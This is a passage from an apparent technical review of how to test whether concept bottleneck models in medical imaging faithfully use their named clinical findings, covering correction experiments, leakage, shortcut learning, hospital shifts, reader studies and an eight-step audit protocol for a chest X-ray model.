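Some of the improvement in diagnosis may also come from how the researchers defined appendicitis. For the 345 children who had no operation, the label required an appendix at least 6 mm wide. Doctors can measure an appendix on ultrasound only if they can see it, and "visibility of the appendix" was one of the nine concepts. Knowing the true value of this concept therefore helps to predict the label, partly because of how the label was defined.

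*A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) uses a language model as the head for skin-lesion diagnosis. A vision-language model scores the findings in a photograph, software turns the scores into a written list, and the language model uses the list to classify the lesion as melanoma or a harmless mole. A clinician can correct the list by editing the words. Replacing all the predicted findings with the true ones improved balanced accuracy on all three image collections.

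The language model had no training on these collections, so the result doesn't come from fitting the head to their labels. It shows that the language model can connect written findings with melanoma. It doesn't show how the vision-language model reads a photograph, because the researchers had discarded all of that model's predictions.

The clearest evidence that the test measures the head comes from Laguna and colleagues, who found a way to correct findings inside an ordinary network. They trained a small model, called a probe, to predict the findings from one of the network's internal layers. They then changed the values in that layer just enough to bring the probe's output close to the true findings, and the later layers computed a new diagnosis from the changed values.

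On chest X-rays, these corrections did not improve an ordinary network. Laguna and colleagues then retrained only the layers after the edited one to diagnose accurately from the corrected values. Corrections now helped noticeably, and the network did better after them than a concept bottleneck model did. Retraining did not change anything up to the edited layer, so the network went from failing the test to passing it without any change in how it processed the X-ray. As described earlier, a network can even learn to pass without being trained to predict its concepts.

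### When corrections do not help

A failed test is more informative. If the head uses each score as a measure of the finding it is named after, and the findings matter for the diagnosis, then replacing the scores with true values should improve the diagnosis. If it doesn't, either one of those assumptions is wrong or the tester entered the corrections in a form the head can't use.

In *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues show how much the form of the correction matters. Their model scores five standard features of a breast lesion, such as its shape and margin, as suggesting either cancer or a benign lesion. They changed only the scores on the wrong side of 0.5. A minimal correction set the probability of a feature's correct label to 0.51, and a maximal one set it to 0.99. The table shows the AUROC for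 cancer.

| Head | No correction | Minimal | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.863 | 0.885 | 0.839 |
| Non-linear | 0.865 | 0.875 | 0.823 |
| Non-linear with side channel | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.851 |

The same linear model passes the test with one kind of correction and fails with the other, although both give the head the same facts. Bunnell and colleagues suggest that the head had learned from uncertain scores and could not handle values as extreme as 0.99. Maximal correction also exaggerates the hardest findings. The encoder is most likely to misjudge an ambiguous margin, and correction then gives that margin a more extreme score than an obvious one that the encoder correctly scored at 0.8.

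The "true" values were uncertain because they came from one radiologist. When a second radiologist rated a sample of the lesions, agreement between the two ranged from a kappa of 0.730 for the margin to 0.309 for the features behind the lesion. Correcting that last concept often replaces the model's guess with a judgement that another radiologist would dispute.

The head with a side channel seems to rely on the named features weakly, so that only large changes affect it. Bunnell and colleagues infer from the third row that it does not use them at all, which goes a little too far because maximal correction lowered its AUROC. The appendicitis model with a side channel also improved only slightly when Marcinkevičs and colleagues corrected all nine findings, but it started at 0.80 and had less room to improve.

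The failure on chest X-rays is more puzzling. Laguna and colleagues asked their models whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, using 13 other labels from the same reports as concepts. The answer nearly summarizes the concepts, since an X-ray that shows pneumonia or a fracture is abnormal. Even so, correcting the concept scores of a post-hoc bottleneck raised accuracy only slightly, left it unchanged or reduced it. The model's head had apparently learned to use the scores in a way that didn't match their names. Leakage is a likely cause, and Parisini and colleagues' leakage measures partly predicted this kind of harm in other models.

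A flat curve can also just mean the test was too small. Correcting the findings made no visible difference to the appendicitis models' predictions of severity. But the test set had fewer than 60 children, probably about a dozen of them with complicated appendicitis, and the results varied considerably between training runs.

### Sixty-two polyp concepts

Ji, Feng and colleagues (2026) used zeroing of concept scores in *Interpretable polyp classification via end-to-end Concept Bottleneck Models* to argue that their model reasons somewhat as doctors do. The model sorts colonoscopy images into conventional polyps, malignant polyps and sessile serrated lesions, which are flat, pale precursors of cancer that doctors easily miss. Its 62 concepts come from clinical classification systems, but BiomedCLIP, a vision-language model, supplied the training scores, and no endoscopist labelled the findings.

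Ji and colleagues zeroed each concept in turn across all the test images. This changed the model's F1, originally 93.79%, by between −0.80 and +0.40 percentage points. They concluded that the model relies on many concepts at once, "mirroring the multi-feature reasoning employed by endoscopists in clinical practice".

The changes are too small to support a strong conclusion. With 508 images, a drop of 0.80 points corresponds to roughly four extra mistakes. The largest drop, for "necrotic or darkened tissue areas", had a standard deviation of 0.75 points across the five test rounds. In a simple t-test on those rounds, none of the ten largest drops differs significantly from zero, even before correcting for testing 62 concepts. The ranking of the most influential concepts, which Ji and colleagues cite as evidence of clinical plausibility, could therefore be mostly due to chance.

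Even if a larger study confirmed that no single concept matters much, at least three explanations could account for that result, and none requires the model to reason like an endoscopist.

The findings may be redundant. The list includes "spontaneous bleeding from the lesion" and "friable tissue that bleeds on contact", which probably occur together in many patients. If either is enough to indicate cancer, removing one barely changes the prediction. A model that relied only on bleeding could therefore appear to weigh many features.

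Leakage would produce the same pattern. Suppose an encoder first classifies a polyp as malignant, then outputs 1 for all twenty concepts that describe malignant polyps and 0 for the rest, and the head counts the concepts for each diagnosis. Zeroing one concept would leave 19 against 0, so the diagnosis would never change. This model would appear to base its diagnoses on even more features than the real model does.

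An encoder of this kind could also have taken an easy shortcut with the polyp images by using sharpness to identify the serrated lesions. Those lesions came as 1,280 × 720 pixel images and the other two groups as 1,920 × 1,080. Ji and colleagues resized all the images to the same dimensions, but a difference in sharpness could have remained.

Finally, the concept names may have little to do with what the scores contain. When Ji and colleagues trained the same architecture without any concept supervision ($\lambda = 0$), its 62 outputs had no connection to the clinical terms, yet F1 was 92.90%, compared with 94.39% at the strongest supervision in the same series. The zeroing experiment used a model with fairly weak supervision ($\lambda = 0.1$). Zeroing one of the 62 outputs in the unsupervised model might well change F1 just as little.

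The last explanation is the easiest to check, by repeating the experiment on the model without concept supervision. If the changes cover about the same range as in the original experiment, the original result did not depend on the named concepts. To test for redundancy, the researchers could zero related concepts together, such as all those that mention bleeding. A large drop would show that the group matters even though no single concept in it does.

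Telling real redundancy from leakage requires expert labels. Endoscopists could mark the findings in a sample of images, including malignant polyps with and without bleeding. If the bleeding scores are equally high in both groups, they follow the diagnosis instead of the finding. If they are higher for the bleeding polyps, the encoder is responding to something more specific than malignancy, and the small effect of zeroing probably reflects findings that occur together in patients.

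### Values and combinations that no patient has

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing produces inputs unlike the training data, and they call the experiment a functional probe rather than a causal test. The meaning of a zero also depends on the model. It means "absent" for a probability and "50% likely" for a logit. In Koh and colleagues' knee model, which uses standardised grades, it would mean "average". The polyp model learned from similarities between images and phrases, which are rarely exactly zero even when the finding is absent. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from losing the finding or from giving the head a value it had never received in training. Replacing the score with its average or another patient's score would keep the value within the normal range.

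Correcting a single score can create a similar problem, because findings change together in patients. Two of the appendicitis concepts are "visibility of the appendix" and "target sign", a ring pattern seen when the ultrasound cuts across the appendix. Suppose the model scores both at 0.8, and a doctor who can't see an appendix changes the first to 0. The head now receives scores that indicate a target sign but no visible appendix, a combination that should never occur in training. The doctor would have to correct the second score as well, since a plain bottleneck model doesn't update related findings by itself.

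Koh and colleagues partly avoided this with the birds by correcting related attributes as a group, so that one answer about wing colour settled every wing-colour score. Clinical findings are harder to group because most of the links between them are only tendencies. An enlarged heart and fluid around the lung often occur together, but correcting the score for one doesn't settle the score for the other.

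The order of corrections also matters. In the lesion example, correcting the regression score first lowered the probability of melanoma to 0.50. Correcting the streaks score first would have raised it to 0.80. Either order gives 0.69 after the second correction. Averaging over many patients and random orders hides these intermediate changes. Verghese and colleagues found with birds that corrections can help on average but still make predictions worse partway through.

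Researchers can also choose an order of corrections that makes the curve rise faster. Koh and colleagues corrected the most useful knee findings first, and Laguna and colleagues got a steeper rise on animal photographs by starting with the most uncertain scores. Both are reasonable ways to save a doctor's time, but curves from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same order. Neither study's curve shows what happens when a doctor corrects whichever finding looks wrong.

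### The case for correcting scores

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* calls intervenability an "operational test" of whether a model correctly uses its concepts. Concept accuracy can't show this, since a model could score every finding perfectly and then not use the scores. Similarly, Koh and colleagues point out that even if a probe can predict joint-space narrowing from an ordinary network's internal layers, the narrowing may not affect the grade.

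Changing concept scores by hand exposes models whose diagnoses don't depend on their concepts. In the lung-nodule model of Ali and colleagues, replacing the concept scores with radiologists' ratings changed no diagnoses. MedCBR would also fail this test, because its classifier doesn't receive the concept scores.

So the defence is right that the test can show whether a model uses its concepts. But in a plain bottleneck, the architecture already guarantees that the diagnosis depends on the scores, so a positive result adds little on that point. The test is most useful for models with side channels or concept embeddings, where the displayed findings might not affect the diagnosis.

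A developer who wants to know whether a model uses its concepts should report how many diagnoses change after corrections, as well as accuracy. Accuracy alone can hide these changes. If corrections turn ten wrong diagnoses into right ones and ten right diagnoses into wrong ones, the accuracy curve stays flat even though twenty diagnoses changed.

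## Tests that a merely compliant model could fail

Passing a test is evidence that a model is faithful only if a merely compliant model would probably fail it. The lookup-table encoder described earlier is an example of a merely compliant model. It diagnoses the image first and then outputs the textbook findings for that diagnosis.

Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be faithful or merely compliant. If 95% of faithful models and 90% of merely compliant ones pass a test, a pass raises the probability of faithfulness from 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If only 10% of merely compliant models pass, a pass raises it to about 90%.

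Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, apply the same idea to measures of faithfulness. They made three explanations of one image classifier: an exact copy of its final layer, a copy with random importance weights, and a completely random one. A good measure should give these explanations progressively worse scores. Under one published measure, predictions from the exact explanation matched the classifier's 9% of the time, while predictions from the completely random one matched 98% of the time. This measure trains a small network between the concepts and the prediction, and that network can apparently make up for meaningless concepts. Another measure gave perfect scores to both the exact explanation and the one with random weights.

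Kumar and Ahuja exempt inherently interpretable models from such checks because the explanation is part of the model. In a concept bottleneck, this reason justifies exempting only the head.

### Ten tests compared

The table shows which premise of the argument from design each test bears on, and how a merely compliant model would probably do.

| Test | Premise | A merely compliant model would probably | Main weakness |
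|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rating | 4, weakly | score well, because its findings suit its diagnosis | rewards vocabulary the designers chose |
| Concept accuracy | 3, weakly | do well where findings and diagnosis go together | one finding can stand in for another |
| Intervention | 1 | improve, perhaps more than a faithful model | mostly measures the head |
| Leakage score | 2 | show high leakage | depends on accurate concept labels |
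| Masking | 3 | keep a finding's score when the finding is hidden | the covering can itself change the score |
| Random-concept control | 2 and 3 | do about as well with random concepts | less informative for short concept lists |
| Constraint removal | 4 | lose much of its agreement with the expert's rules | doesn't test the encoder |
| Planted shortcut | 2 and 3 | follow the shortcut | covers only the shortcut planted |
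| Change of hospital | 3 | get worse if its clues are local | some shortcuts exist at every hospital |
| Edited image | 3 | change several scores together, or none | the edit may alter more than one finding |

Random-concept controls, constraint removal and planted shortcuts usually involve training a new model. They therefore test a design or a training method, and the model a hospital has bought may behave differently.

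### Benchmarks with a known rule

In medical data, nobody knows the exact rule that connects the findings to the diagnosis. *Measuring What Matters* avoids this problem by using pictures of two types of fictional robot. The researchers chose the formula that determines each robot's type from nine body parts, so they know exactly what a correct model should do when they hide a concept or corrupt its labels.

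One test needs no extra labels. The researchers rounded a model's concept scores, so that 0.8 became 1 and 0.3 became 0. Rounding didn't change whether any concept counted as present, so a head that used only the presence of each concept should have given nearly the same answers. But models trained on automatically generated concepts became less accurate, by about as much as when the researchers entered the true values. For a bottleneck with concepts labelled by CLIP, entering the true values for all uncertain concepts lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

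The researchers conclude that these models relied on leakage, which is lost whenever the scores are replaced. Rounding also removes real uncertainty and gives the head more extreme values than it was trained on, and these effects may have caused some of the fall. Models trained on accurately labelled concepts gained more from the true values than from their own rounded predictions, as they should.

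The benchmark also shows how a mistaken expert rule can look like an improvement. In the true formula, having knees has a negative weight. The researchers forbade negative weights on knees, as an expert might reasonably have done, because both types of robot can have them. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%. On new images, the constrained model was more accurate than the unconstrained one, because the encoder detected knees no better than chance and the constraint made the head ignore them. The harm became visible only when the researchers corrected every concept. The unconstrained model then gained about 8 points and the constrained one only 1 to 2, which left the unconstrained model ahead.

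XpertCausal also became more accurate when its developers imposed a radiologist's rules. The robots show that even a wrong rule can raise accuracy if it suppresses a finding that the encoder detects badly, so the gain doesn't show that the rules are right.

A simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80% of the concepts correctly. The expert's corrections recovered 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, but the language model's recovered only 11% because its errors were concentrated on knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

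Robots with clearly defined parts are much easier to describe than diseased lungs. The researchers offer the benchmark for diagnosing faults and don't expect its accuracy figures to carry over to real data.

### Where the accuracy comes from

In October 2026, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues asked in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* how much of a model's accuracy its concepts can explain. CUB is the collection of bird photographs used in many of the studies described earlier.

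Saralajew and colleagues first trained classifiers using only the attributes that human annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds. A standard bottleneck reached 72.6% and a concept embedding model 76.9%, so both used much more information than the recorded attributes contain. Some of this extra information may be legitimate, because the annotators made mistakes and a yes-or-no label can't record how curved a beak is. The researchers therefore treat 37% as a rough reference rather than an upper limit.

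Concept accuracy was a clearer sign of compliance. The species-level attribute lists that most researchers train on match the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. An encoder that predicted exactly what the annotators recorded would therefore score about 82% against those lists. The two models scored about 95%, which is possible only if they predict attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the photograph. The lookup-table encoder does the same with diseases.

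As part of the audit, Saralajew and colleagues also checked whether information bypassed the displayed scores. They trained a simple classifier on those scores and subtracted its accuracy from the model's own. For the concept embedding model, the gap was 7.2 points with species lists and 15.3 points with labels for each photograph. For the standard bottleneck, the gaps were 3.6 and 1.0 points, respectively. A standard bottleneck uses only the scores to reach its answer, so its gaps probably reflect how the researchers fitted the classifier. They suggest how large a gap can arise without any bypass.

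Restricting the encoder's input had the largest effect. When each concept score came from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, the accuracy of species predictions from the scores fell from 72% to 43%, close to the reference. Concept accuracy fell only from 95.8% to 90.4%. Adding joint training raised species accuracy to 55% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%.

Even the restricted encoder often used the wrong part of the bird. When the attribute labels came from species lists, the strongest response was near the right place for 80% of head attributes but only 18% of body attributes, because the head identifies the species well. When each photograph had its own labels, the response was near the right place for 59% of head attributes and 46% of body attributes.

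The developer of a chest X-ray model could run the same audit by having radiologists mark the findings on each film. Labels taken from radiologists' reports could lead to the same behaviour as the species lists, because reports may favour findings that support the diagnosis.

### Planted shortcuts

Ordinary test sets tend not to reveal shortcuts. Developers usually split one collection of images into training and test sets, so a misleading pattern in one often appears in the other (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

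Chest drains are a well-known example. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a network whose AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.940 in images with drains and 0.770 in images without them.

A balanced test set exposes this kind of shortcut. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, and reports accuracy for the worst of the four groups. A network that only detects drains would classify every patient correctly in two groups and incorrectly in the other two, so its average accuracy would be 50% and its worst-group accuracy 0%.

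Balancing requires the tester to know the shortcut and find enough exceptions to it. A developer could instead create a shortcut by adding a small dot to 90% of the training films that show heart failure and to 10% of the others. After training a bottleneck model on these films, the developer would test it on the same new films with and without the dot. In a plain bottleneck, the dot can affect the diagnosis only through the concept scores. If the dot raises the "enlarged heart" score by 0.2, the developer knows that the shortcut is hidden under that concept's name.

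Training the encoder without the diagnosis would reduce this effect but might not remove it. Patients with heart failure often have enlarged hearts, so the dot would also help predict an enlarged heart. Passing the test would show only that the training method kept the model from relying on this dot, and a natural shortcut might be easier to learn.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* also describes a search for shortcuts that nobody has specified. The method splits a network's internal numbers into 12,288 features, keeps the 120 that best separate films with and without pneumothorax, and asks a language model how likely each is to be spurious.

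### Moving to another hospital

A model can use the hospital where an image was taken as a shortcut to the diagnosis if most of that hospital's patients have the disease. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, created an extreme version of this problem. In one training set, images of one class of skin lesion came from a hospital in one city and images of the other class came from a hospital in another. The test set reversed the pairing, so a model that had learned to recognise the hospital would misclassify nearly every image. They did the same with two chest X-ray collections, and with characteristics such as age, sex and the patient's position.

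Their own model, KnoBo, is a concept bottleneck with 150 concepts that GPT-4 generated from medical articles. A separate small classifier scores each concept. The X-ray classifiers were trained on MIMIC-CXR images and reports, not on the collections used in the test. A penalty pulls each weight in the head towards the sign that a language model labelled medically correct. Each cell below gives accuracy with the original pairing, then with the pairing reversed.

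| Model | Two X-ray collections | Two skin hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (vision transformer) | 99.9%, 0.1% | 99.2%, 10.0% |
| Post-hoc bottleneck with side channel | 99.6%, 8.2% | 100%, 26.8% |
| KnoBo | 91.6%, 52.3% | 88.2%, 77.5% |

Using the same concept list as KnoBo did not stop the post-hoc bottleneck from behaving much like the ordinary network. The most likely reason is its side channel, although the post-hoc bottleneck also scored the concepts differently from KnoBo.

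KnoBo's result for skin lesions is impressive, but its 52.3% accuracy on the X-rays is little better than guessing between two equally common answers. The model was no longer consistently misled on the X-rays, though it could hardly diagnose them. When Yang and colleagues reversed age and position on X-rays, KnoBo's accuracy was 38.8% for age and 45.3% for position. Accuracy below 50% means that its diagnoses still partly followed the misleading characteristic. That could happen even to a well-grounded encoder, because age affects real findings.

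Another comparison shows that the bottleneck may not be the main source of KnoBo's robustness. Yang and colleagues trained a network on the same concept data but gave it an ordinary classification layer, with no concept scores between the image and the answer. Over the five reversed X-ray tests, it averaged 55.1%, against 58.8% for KnoBo and 17.0% for the standard vision transformer. The bottleneck made more difference on skin lesions, where KnoBo scored 70.5% and the network without it scored 59.1%. On X-rays, then, most of the benefit came from training the network on clinical findings.

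Testing a model on real data from another hospital is less extreme, but the results are harder to interpret. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* describes a comparison of four chest X-ray collections in which no type of network was consistently robust, and differences between the datasets mattered more than network design. A faithful model can fail at a new hospital because the X-ray machines are different, and an unfaithful one can succeed by recognizing the drains that both hospitals use to treat pneumothorax.

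### Changing one finding in the image

Image generators can now alter a single finding in a patient's X-ray. Suppose a tester uses one to add fluid at the base of one lung to 100 normal films. A well-grounded encoder's effusion score might rise from 0.1 to 0.8 while its score for an enlarged heart stays at 0.1. The lookup-table encoder would raise both scores if the fluid led it to diagnose heart failure, and would change neither if it didn't.

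*RoentMod* (2025) describes an editor for this purpose that combines a chest X-ray generator with a general image-editing model. Its developers suspect that training a network on many diseases at once teaches it to use one disease as a sign of another, and their tests suggest that leading chest X-ray models may do this. Most concept encoders also learn many findings at once, so they could learn the same shortcut.

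The editor can make the same mistake. If it was trained on images of patients who had both fluid and large hearts, it might enlarge the heart slightly whenever it was asked to add fluid. A rise in both scores would then be correct. Radiologists who don't know the model's scores should therefore check the edited films and measure the heart before and after the edit.

When the generator determines the change, it alters an image until the classifier's answer changes, and doctors must again identify what is different. DeGrave and colleagues (2023) combined generated images with physicians' expertise in this way to audit medical-image classifiers.

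### Models that never received a concept list

XpertXAI could describe an X-ray only in a radiologist's terms. A network trained on diagnoses alone has no such restriction and might not have learned to detect blue-white veils, so evidence that it has is more informative.

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) examined such a network, which separated melanomas from other skin lesions. For each internal unit (neuron), their software collected the image patches that activated it most. A vision-language model trained on skin images then compared those patches with written descriptions. These covered the ABCDE rule, which adds "evolving" to the four ABCD criteria, as well as signs of harmless lesions and known distractions such as hair and rulers. The researchers separately estimated how much each unit contributed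 to a diagnosis.

The network had units for blue-white veils, irregular streaks and regular borders, and also for red skin, blue plasters and measuring scales. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while measuring scales counted slightly more towards melanoma.

These labels are not fully independent, because the software assigns each unit the best-fitting description from a list, and a list of ABCDE terms makes ABCDE labels more likely. It can, however, leave a unit unlabelled when nothing fits. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would show how many matches arise by chance. "Evolving" is also a poor fit, because one photograph can't show change. Dreyer and colleagues used a crusty surface to represent it.

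They then tested whether the labels identified everything that mattered by removing 40 of the 512 units in one layer, whose labels indicated distractions. Adding a red tint to photographs still lowered accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%, so those units did not contain all the network's information about red skin. The labels had identified a real shortcut, but only part of how the network used it. Retraining the network on photographs with artificial distractions worked much better than removing the units.

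*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Lateef and colleagues, 2026) started with a much wider vocabulary, including the 20,000 most common English words. For each word, the method finds a direction in the model's internal numbers and estimates how much a small step in that direction would change the answer.

Researchers asked a multimodal model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays. One of the highest-ranked concepts was "wiring", which a radiologist's list of chest findings would probably not have included. It responded most to films showing pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. These devices show that doctors already thought the patient was ill, so a model that relies on them is partly copying an earlier medical judgement.

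The concept names still needed checking against the images. For skin lesions, "tattoo" and "purpura" (bleeding under the skin) ranked highly, but the images that activated them most showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy. Janizek and colleagues then added coloured dots to generated pictures of plain skin, which raised the model's probability of malignancy, as predicted. When the prompt included example cases, the effect disappeared for lighter skin but remained for darker skin, so the result of a shortcut test with one prompt may not hold for another.

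They also tested the method on artificial images where they could measure each feature's true effect. It worked for six of eight pairs of features but failed for the two that concerned position, such as left and right. Position matters on a chest X-ray, so a low rank for a positional concept would mean little.

### What studies with clinicians measure

Studies with doctors usually measure whether explanations increase trust or improve diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024) summarises an earlier study by Chanda and colleagues (also 2024) of a concept bottleneck that explained its diagnoses with established features of melanomas and moles. Dermatologists reported more trust and confidence with it than with a system that gave only a diagnosis. Their accuracy also rose, but not significantly.

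In the newer study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions with a system that displayed only its diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same lesions with the system's explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, equivalent to about half a lesion more diagnosed correctly per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. Everyone saw the explanations second, so practice could have contributed to the gain, though Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that dermatologists rarely remember individual images.

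The new system gave the dermatologist a feature, such as radial lines at the edge of the lesion, as the reason it had predicted melanoma. But it had separate output layers for the diagnosis and the features. Both layers used the same internal representation of the image, and nothing required the diagnosis to depend on the named feature. The design therefore fails premise 1, but the dermatologists benefited anyway.

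An explanation can help without being faithful, because a correct statement about radial lines is useful regardless of how the system reached its diagnosis. Dermatologists agreed with the system in 644 of 753 cases without explanations and 658 with them, so they may also have followed it more often. The classifier's balanced accuracy on its main test set was 86.5%, higher than the dermatologists' own, so following it more often would tend to raise their accuracy.

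Eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked at more points when they disagreed with the system than when they agreed. With explanations present, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. This suggests that they examined the cases they disagreed on more carefully, but it doesn't show whether the explanations were faithful to the model.

Helping doctors detect the model's errors is closer to what hospitals need. A study of this would take cases the model got wrong and count how often doctors rejected its diagnosis, with and without explanations. Bad explanations can also harm doctors' performance. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) mentions an experiment in which readers became less accurate when software was deliberately set to mark the wrong places.

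Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration treat fidelity (their term for faithfulness) and usefulness (the effect on the doctor's performance) as separate criteria. A reader study could help separate the two by giving a third group of doctors explanations from a lookup table. If that group did equally well, the benefit would not depend on faithfulness.

### A protocol for one chest X-ray model

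Suppose a hospital is considering a plain bottleneck model that diagnoses pneumothorax from four findings: a visible lung edge, no lung markings beyond that edge, a shifted windpipe, and an unusually deep corner between the diaphragm and the ribs. The encoder learned these findings from reports, and the head is linear. The check that takes the least effort comes first, and the third step reuses the radiologists' marks from the second.

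1. Give the head one patient's scores alongside another patient's film. The diagnosis should follow the scores. If it ever follows the film, the model has a side channel and fails premise 1.

2. Ask radiologists to mark the four findings on several hundred films without seeing the reports or the model's output. Then look only at patients with pneumothorax and measure how well the windpipe score separates those with a shifted windpipe from those without. The lookup-table encoder gives all the patients it diagnoses with pneumothorax the same scores, so its AUROC in this group would be about 0.5. A result near 0.5 counts against the score, even if its accuracy across all patients is high.

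3. Train a flexible head on the radiologists' marks to estimate how much the findings alone can explain. If the model is clearly more accurate than this head, it is probably using other information. Replace its scores with its own rounded answers as well. A large fall in accuracy counts against premise 2, unless the radiologists were also unsure about the same films.

4. Replace the four concept directions with random ones and retrain the head. Four random scores should capture little of what the encoder knows. If the diagnoses are just as accurate, their accuracy is no evidence that the scores measure the named findings.

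5. Test equal numbers of patients with and without pneumothorax, and with and without a drain. With 25 patients in a group, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 16 points, so 100 per group would be better. Compare the concept scores as well as the diagnoses. If patients without pneumothorax have higher lung-edge scores when a drain is present, that counts against premise 3.

6. Digitally remove the drain from some films and the visible lung edge from others, and have a radiologist check the edits. Removing the drain should leave the lung-edge score almost unchanged, and removing the edge should lower it. The opposite pattern would be strong evidence that the score depends on the drain.

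7. Run the model at a second hospital without retraining, and have radiologists mark the findings there too. If the diagnoses remain accurate but the concept scores do not, the diagnoses can't have depended on correct findings. If the scores remain accurate but the diagnoses do not, the head is the more likely problem. If both get worse, the encoder may have relied on local clues or may be struggling with different equipment.

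8. Ask clinicians to review the head's weights, then run a reader study that includes cases the model got wrong and a group that receives lookup-table explanations. A negative weight on a visible lung edge would count against premise 4. If doctors trust the lookup table's explanations as much as the model's, their trust is not evidence that the model is faithful.
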